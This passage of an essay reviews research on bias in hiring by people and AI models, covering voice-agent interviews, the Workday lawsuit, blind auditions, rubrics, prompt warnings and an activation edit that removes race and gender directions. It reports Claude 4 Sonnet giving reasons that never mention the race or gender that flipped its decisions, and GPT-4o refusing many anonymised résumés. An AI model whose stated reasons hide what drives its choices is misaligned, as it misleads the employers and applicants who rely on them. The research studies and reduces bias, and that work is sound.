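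Each participant also took an IAT that measured associations between race and social status, either before or after choosing candidates. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first could lead to a 13% increase in the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype. This is weak evidence that the test helped, because the effect of the order depended on the status of the job, and no direct comparison between people who took the IAT before and after was statistically significant. Participants' IAT scores did not help to predict their choices either.

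Studies of real employers don't clearly show whether managers should follow software more or less. Bommasani and colleagues cite Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis's 2024 study of one large company as evidence that people advised by an algorithm can discriminate more than people deciding alone. But Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues found in 2018 that managers who overruled recommendations from an automated job test tended to hire less productive workers. A manager who ignores the software may avoid its bias but add their own or lose useful information.

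### When software conducts the interview

Software can also conduct the interview while a person makes the hiring decision. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied this with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, human recruiters assessed the interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

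*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, reports that the main comparison covered 53,660 applications. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, applicants interviewed by the agent were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days. These figures cover all the applicants in each group, so the 30-day figure largely reflects the higher number who started. Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in productivity, so the extra hires do not seem to have been worse workers.

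Applicants interviewed by the agent were also about half as likely to report gender discrimination. This is encouraging, but applicants can't see how an interviewer treats other people, and some may assume a machine is fair. Comparing men's and women's offer rates would test for discrimination more directly.

Interview transcripts suggest why the agent may have done better. It interviewed applicants more consistently than human recruiters did while still responding to what each one said, and its interviews produced more information relevant to hiring. Word and colleagues' experiments in the 1970s suggested that a cold interviewer can make a candidate perform worse. An agent that treats everyone alike would remove that source of bias, though the recruiter who assesses the answers may still be biased.

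eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* also reports drawbacks to the agent. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of its interviews, applicants found it less natural than a person, and recruiters needed about twice as long to review its interviews. The results may not apply to a scholarship final, where a panel asks about a candidate's ideas instead of conducting thousands of similar interviews.

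### Who decides not to apply?

About 80% of applicants given a choice picked the voice agent. But they had already applied, and people who dislike being judged by AI may not apply at all. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports a preregistered online experiment on the decision to apply.

Participants wrote a job application, then decided whether to enter it in a competition for money. They made this choice for four kinds of judge: a human, ChatGPT, a human advised by ChatGPT, and ChatGPT advised by a human. The share who entered was lower with ChatGPT alone than with a human alone, by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Some people also stayed out when a human and ChatGPT judged together, so involving a human did not fully remove the effect.

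The fall came mainly from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. Women in this group received the highest average scores from ChatGPT but applied least often. A judge that favoured these women could therefore still choose few of them. Whether evaluators knew the applicants' gender made no difference to who applied.

The additional fall among women was only 1.4 points, and a real employer could see a very different result. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a field study of technology hiring by Avery and colleagues (2024), in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. Many women in that study seem to have expected AI to be more objective than a person. But announcing AI screening may also change applicants' impression of the employer, so the effect may not come only from whether a person or AI assesses them. An auditor who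 compared selection rates only among applicants would miss the effect on people who did not apply.

### Why intent matters less in law

Whether a bias is implicit depends partly on intention, but under US adverse-impact (also called disparate-impact) rules, a claimant doesn't have to prove what the employer intended. The claimant shows that a hiring practice selects one group at a much lower rate. The employer can answer that the job requires the practice, and the claimant can reply that another practice would meet the same need with less harm to the group.

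These rules are useful for judging software because a court doesn't have to decide whether a program can intend anything. They also apply to human recruiters who believe they are fair. But adverse impact alone does not make a practice illegal. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics could have built programs that had smaller gaps and served employers equally well, so their figures don't show that anyone broke the law.

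In the best-known US case on hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 over alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Many employers use Workday's software to handle applications. According to a May 2025 court order in the case, Mobley says he made more than 100 applications through the platform and that every one failed. Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the lawsuit also tests whether a vendor can be liable for what its software does.

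In that order, the judge provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together, even though they had applied for different jobs at different companies. More than 15,000 have joined. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view in other cases. But the age claim is still going ahead, and in June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss other claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

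On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing the age claim and to reject wider group claims about race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each employer sets up the software differently, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. The case has not yet established whether the software discriminated.

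In the pymetrics study, adverse impact differed between positions even though one vendor had built all the software. This supports the argument that a court in such a dispute should not treat every job alike. But applicants find it harder to sue separately, because each person sees only their own rejections and few could afford to analyse a vendor's records.

President Trump ordered the main federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had supported Mobley earlier in the case, deleted its guidance on AI and adverse impact. The order limits agencies but does not repeal the laws, and Mobley's private lawsuit has continued.

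New York City has a more specific rule, Local Law 144, passed in 2021, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit. Bommasani and colleagues point out that employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them, and many conclude that it doesn't. They add that the city's guidance seems to let an auditor combine a vendor's data from several employers, which could hide adverse impact in the same way as combining the warehouse and finance jobs.

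The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for developers and employers in advance, so enforcing them does not depend on a rejected applicant proving discrimination. It classes software for recruiting and evaluating candidates as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for recruitment software as December 2, 2027. The same date applies to stand-alone high-risk systems in education, which could matter to universities that use software to assess applicants.

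Employers must already support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell candidates when they are speaking to a machine, as The Next Web's *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls* notes. The later requirement for human oversight will let a person question the software's recommendations, but most participants in Wilson's experiment could do so too and still followed the recommendations they were given.

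## What reduces bias in people, and do the same remedies work on models?

Since people often follow biased recommendations, it may be safer to prevent bias than to rely on someone catching it. An employer or scholarship panel can hide who the candidate is, set the criteria before anyone reads an application, tell the judge to be fair, or try to make the judge less biased. Researchers have tried all four on people, and each has a counterpart for models.

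### Hiding who the candidate is

The most famous evidence for hiding identity comes from American orchestras, many of which began to put a screen between musicians and the jury at auditions. Goldin and Rouse (1997) reported in *Orchestrating Impartiality* that a screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50% and her chance of winning the final severalfold.

The version they published in 2000 used audition records from eight orchestras. Across all candidates, women did slightly worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse thought that screens might have attracted weaker female candidates, so they also compared musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The table shows how often these musicians got through each round.

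| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |

The 50% increase roughly matches the rise from 19.3% to 28.6%. But the result for finals compares four wins in 17 attempts with two in 23, and these numbers are far too small to show a severalfold increase. In semifinals, the screen seemed to hurt women. After adjustment for factors such as year and instrument, a screen improved women's chances in the preliminary round by about 11 percentage points relative to men's, with a margin of error from −2 to 24. The effect on who got the job was not statistically significant.

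Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, wrote that he could not work out where Goldin and Rouse's 50% figure came from, according to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). Another critique, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, concludes that their study contains no statistically significant evidence that blind auditions helped women. Christina Hoff Sommers points out that Goldin and Rouse warned several times about small samples and contradictory results, but that few readers seem to have noticed. Her article is described in Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019).

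The data are too noisy to show whether screens helped women a lot, a little or not at all. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, extended the research and found that orchestras hired more Asian musicians after introducing screens. But All About Work's *Using "Blind" Hiring To Increase Workplace Diversity* (2020) describes a New York Times story suggesting that screens had not improved racial diversity overall. Both could be right, since screens can help only musicians who reach an audition.

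Hiding names can also hurt the people it is meant to help. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a French programme in which the public employment service randomly sent firms either ordinary or anonymous résumés. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. According to the French report on the programme, about one minority candidate in 10 got an interview when the firm could see names, and one in 22 when it could not.

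Behaghel and colleagues give two reasons. First, firms chose whether to take part, and those that volunteered may already have been treating minority candidates well. The results therefore don't show what would happen at firms that discriminate against minorities, which are the ones the policy was mainly for. Second, recruiters may hold a gap in employment against a candidate less if the name suggests that the candidate has had a harder time finding work, and they can't make that allowance when the name is hidden.

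An Australian government trial in 2017 had a similar result for gender. More than 2,000 public servants shortlisted imaginary candidates. They favoured women when they could see names, so removing the names slightly reduced the number of women they chose. Hiding identity removes the effect of a name, whether it helped or hurt the candidate.

Since many recent models favour women, hiding names from them should tend to lower women's scores. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this in Japan, where women hold about 11% of managerial positions. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and put each under 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored them from 1 to 10. A female name raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average. When a program replaced the names with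 a placeholder, nearly all the gap disappeared.

This was to be expected, because the male and female versions were identical once the names were removed. The scores still varied randomly, with the models giving identical requests different scores 17% of the time. These differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, more than three times the average gender gap. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés without names, apparently because the placeholder set off its safety filter. An employer who hid names to protect applicants could get no score for many of them.

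Real résumés by men and women differ in more than the name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and either a man or a woman. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models they tested scored at least 0.92 at identifying ethnicity and 0.91 at identifying gender. Languages revealed ethnicity almost by themselves, and removing them lowered one model's ethnicity score from 0.97 to 0.13. Hobbies and activities mainly revealed gender.

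The 18 models in the hiring tests generally favoured résumés with details suggesting that the applicant was a Chinese or white man. Many real résumés would give fewer such clues, because the researchers chose stereotyped details, such as building computers for men and baking for women. But removing such details would also remove information that some employers need, such as which languages an applicant speaks.

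Wording is even harder to hide. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, male versions of a résumé got higher pay estimates. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for only about a third to three-fifths of the gap. Gendered descriptions accounted for the rest, which would remain if an employer removed only the names. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) reports that gender was still easy to recover from German résumés written by models, even after the researchers had removed identifying details and made the wording gender-neutral. One clue was the German word for "goal-oriented". Ethnicity was much harder to recover.

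### Fixing the criteria first

Hiding identity does not stop a judge from changing the standards to suit a preferred candidate. In 2005, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a male or female applicant for police chief who had either experience on the streets or a good formal education. Participants decided that the job required whichever strengths the man had, even though they did not see the man and the woman as having different strengths. For a post as professor of women's studies, they changed the criteria in favour of the woman.

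When participants had to say which criteria mattered before they learned the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This supports the idea that changing criteria caused the bias, as it seems to have done among Hodson's students. But this was a laboratory experiment with imaginary applicants, and real employers often see candidates before deciding what they want.

Structured interviews apply the same idea, because the employer chooses the questions and the rating scale in advance. A 1998 meta-analysis by Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth found that interviewers rated Black and Hispanic applicants about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than white applicants on average, and that the gaps tended to be smaller in more structured interviews. Julie McCarthy and colleagues (2010) studied highly structured interviews with nearly 20,000 applicants for a managerial job. The ratings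 were not related to the applicants' race or gender, or to whether the applicant and interviewer shared the same race or gender.

These studies compared real applicants, so they can't show that structure caused the smaller gaps. Employers who use structured interviews may also take more care in other ways. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that structured interviews also predict later job performance better, with a correlation of .42 compared with .19 for unstructured ones. Employers would therefore have good reason to use structured interviews even if they had no effect on bias.

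The counterpart for a model is a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with a scale for each. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave every model the same four criteria: relevance to the role, professional experience, fit with Japanese workplace culture, and an overall evaluation. Women still scored higher, by 0.14 points on cultural fit and 0.16 overall. Both criteria are vague enough for a name to influence the score. A rubric that gave points for a certain accounting qualification would make that harder. The study had no condition without a rubric, so it doesn't show whether the rubric reduced the bias.

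Having a model score candidates one at a time can also reduce bias. In Rozado's experiments, it made women's advantage negligible. It is an easy precaution, but it doesn't protect against every bias, as the Japanese results show.

If a model does have to compare candidates, an employer can at least stop their order from deciding the result. Tan and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the two résumés in opposite positions. They gave a résumé one point for a win and half a point for a tie, then averaged the two scores. If a model always picks the first résumé, each résumé wins once and averages half a point. A résumé that wins in both positions averages a full point, which suggests that the model chose it for something in its content.

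Swapping the order of two candidates and asking again doubles the number of requests. Four candidates can appear in 24 different orders, so with longer lists an employer would have to try a random selection of orders. Varying the order removes the advantage that an alphabetical list gives Adams over Young, but it doesn't remove a model's bias toward one group if that bias appears in every position.

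### Telling the judge to be fair

Many organisations instead rely on training that asks people to watch for their own bias. Edward Chang and colleagues (2019) tested a one-hour online course about bias against women in an experiment with 3,016 employees of a global company. A control group took a course on an unrelated subject. The researchers tracked employees' attitudes and real decisions at work for up to 20 weeks. The course improved attitudes among groups that had been less supportive of women, but did not change their behaviour. It changed some behaviour only among groups that were already strongly supportive.

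A British experiment had more encouraging results but was a less demanding test. In Accent Bias Britain's *Reducing bias through training*, 480 members of the public rated three candidates for a job at a law firm. One candidate spoke with Received Pronunciation, and the others had the two working-class southern accents rated low in the earlier survey. Before listening, each participant received one of five messages or none.

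All five messages had some effect, but telling people that accent bias exists reduced the gaps most consistently. Other groups were asked to ignore irrelevant information, commit to objective criteria, expect to justify their decisions or think about the benefits of diversity, and each of these messages worked only for some participants or some candidates. The ranking of the messages is uncertain because each group had only about 80 people. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading the message, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until a recruiter's next interview. Accent Bias Britain recommends the message about accent bias to recruiters, but the participants weren't recruiters.

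An employer can repeat a warning to a model with every application, whereas a recruiter may forget one. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The average advantage for women fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that chance could explain. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about two-fifths. The researchers tried only one wording, and another might have worked better. Removing the name prevents the models from responding to it, which this instruction did not do.

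Asking a model to explain its decision is like telling people they will have to justify theirs. In the Singapore experiment, asking for two or three sentences of explanation before the decision did not consistently make it fairer, and may have increased bias in some models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neither a request for reasons nor a statement encouraging diversity reliably reduced gender bias. Both worked best on pay, where the models favoured men.

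Earlier researchers had been more optimistic about instructions, and a simple test by Karvonen and Marks in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* shows why. They first had models read real résumés from IT workers under names that signalled race and gender. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of principles. Averaged over the four warnings, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about two percentage points in any of the four open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download.

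They then kept the warnings and added the company's name, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when they were also told to select only the top 10% of candidates. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller.

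The models still favoured Black applicants and women by about the same amount after the researchers deleted the passages in praise of diversity from Meta's page, so those passages probably don't explain the bias. The researchers don't know what does, so an employer can't predict which details will bring a bias back. An employer that adds a paragraph about the company to a prompt it has already tested would have to test it again.

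Reading the model's explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her 20 years of experience, engineering degree and leadership. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, giving as one reason that he had not worked at a modern technology company.

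### Changing the judge

Short exercises rarely change people for long. Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine exercises meant to reduce racial bias on the IAT, with more than 6,000 participants. All nine lowered scores immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. Even a lasting drop in scores might not have mattered much, since Forscher's review found no sign that changes in scores explain changes in behaviour.

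Patricia Devine and colleagues (2017) have more promising evidence because they measured hiring, which matters more than what most studies of bias training measure. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, researchers randomly chose which of 92 science and medical departments, or groups of departments, to offer a workshop that treated gender bias as a habit people can break. Afterwards, women's share of new hires rose by an estimated 18 percentage points in the departments offered the workshop and stayed about the same in the others. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and departments hire few people each year, so the study needs repeating elsewhere.

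Developers can change a model more permanently, because post-training alters the weights in every copy. But post-training can leave associations in place or push decisions too far the other way. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test for bias that a model's ordinary decisions don't show. Researchers calculate the average difference between two demographic groups in the numbers the model computes internally. They then add that difference as the model processes individual credit applications, and count how many decisions flip. If more decisions flip in one direction than in the other, the model does not treat the groups symmetrically, even if it normally approves both equally often.

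Karvonen and Marks used a similar difference to remove bias. As a model reads a text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. The researchers recorded these lists for invented scenarios that differed in the race of the person described, and averaged them for each racial group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction that stands for race inside the model. They could then calculate any list's position along that direction and change it:

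new list = old list − (position − midpoint) × direction

The midpoint is halfway between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 4 for white people and −2 for Black people, the midpoint is 1. A list at 3.5 moves down by 2.5, and a list at −2.5 moves up by 3.5. Both end at 1, so the model can no longer tell them apart along that direction. Information stored in other directions stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, in every layer and for every piece of text.

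The edit reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all of them, including the 11-point gap in Mistral Small. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a university. Before the edit, models had favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the direction for race using names and other explicit signals in invented scenarios, so the edit's success with universities suggests that the direction captured something broader than names. An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan to edit out racial bias removed only about half of it and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

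The next table shows what else the edit changed. The general knowledge test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The acceptance rates come from the prompts with realistic details.

| Model | General knowledge, before → after | Applicants accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
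| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the increase for Gemma-3 12B. Raising one group to the other's level raises the average by only half the gap between them. Even if this model had started with gaps of 11 points for both race and gender, closing them would have raised its acceptance rate by about 11 points at most, and it rose by 13.5. The edit probably made the model more lenient towards everyone. Mistral Small became stricter, so it rejected some Black applicants it would have accepted before. An employer would need to check whether an edited model still picks the strongest candidates, which the general knowledge test doesn't measure.

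The researchers edited only directions for Black and white people and for men and women, so the results don't show what would happen to bias by age, disability or caste. They also left out detailed job descriptions, which most employers would include. Added details had brought the bias back before, so the edit also needs testing with detailed job descriptions.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
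|---|---|---|
| Hiding identity | Context that might help a disadvantaged candidate | Clues in schools, languages, hobbies and wording |
| Fixing criteria and varying the order | Preparation time, and extra requests to a model | Bias in the criteria, or in judging who meets them |
| Training people or instructing models | Staff time for people, almost nothing for models | Most of the bias, in several of the tests |
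| Changing the judge | Long programmes for people, access to a model's internal numbers | Groups that the training or edit did not cover |

Adding a sentence to the prompt is the easiest remedy for a model and among the least reliable. The edit to the model's internal numbers worked much better, but only the company that runs a model can make it, so an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't. Such an employer can still remove names, use specific criteria, vary the order and test the complete prompt with matched applications.

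### Is equal treatment the right target?

By the standard used in most of these experiments, a judge is fair if identical files get the same result whoever sent them. A model that favours Black applicants is therefore just as biased as one that favours white applicants by the same amount. One of the warnings Karvonen and Marks gave models also prohibits discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups.

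Identical files may not represent equal achievements. Suppose two scholarship applicants have the same marks, but one had private tutors and the other worked 20 hours a week to help support her family. A panel that scores them equally treats the records fairly, but it may underestimate what the second applicant could do with the same support. The French recruiters may have made this kind of allowance when they could see names.

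Whether equal scores underestimate some applicants is partly a question of fact. In 2014, England's funding council for universities reported that state-school students tended to get better degrees than private-school students with the same entry grades. A panel trying to predict success at university would therefore have a reason to give state-school applicants some extra credit. The comparison could come out differently for another group or kind of record, so a panel would have to check each one.

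*PopResume* (2026) makes a related criticism of tests that insert names associated with a group into résumés. A person's group can affect their education and work history, which then affect their score. Assigning names at random breaks the link between group and background, so the test can't show how much of a gap between real groups comes through qualifications and how much through other routes. A model's scores could be the same for every name and still produce what Bohren and colleagues call systemic discrimination, by rewarding experience that some groups had less chance to get.

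A judge can take hardship into account without giving extra points for belonging to a group, which is a crude measure of hardship. Such points would help a wealthy applicant from a disadvantaged group and do nothing for a poor applicant from an advantaged one. A panel can instead ask directly about income, schooling or caring duties. The law may also limit the panel's choice. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, but said that universities could still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

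Some people who have benefited from equal treatment also question it. In New Music USA's *Eyes Wide Shut*, a musician describes playing for an orchestra's concertmaster, who did not seem impressed, and then winning a job in the same orchestra from behind a screen. The musician opposes blind auditions, arguing that an orchestra should be able to consider more than how someone sounds. Better measurement of bias can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the job requires.

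A panel can accept the case for making allowances for hardship and still object to a model that favours certain names. Nobody chose the 11-point preference in Mistral Small, and it did not depend on whether an applicant had faced hardship. If a panel wants to give credit for obstacles, it can write that into its criteria, tell applicants and check that the model applies the rule.
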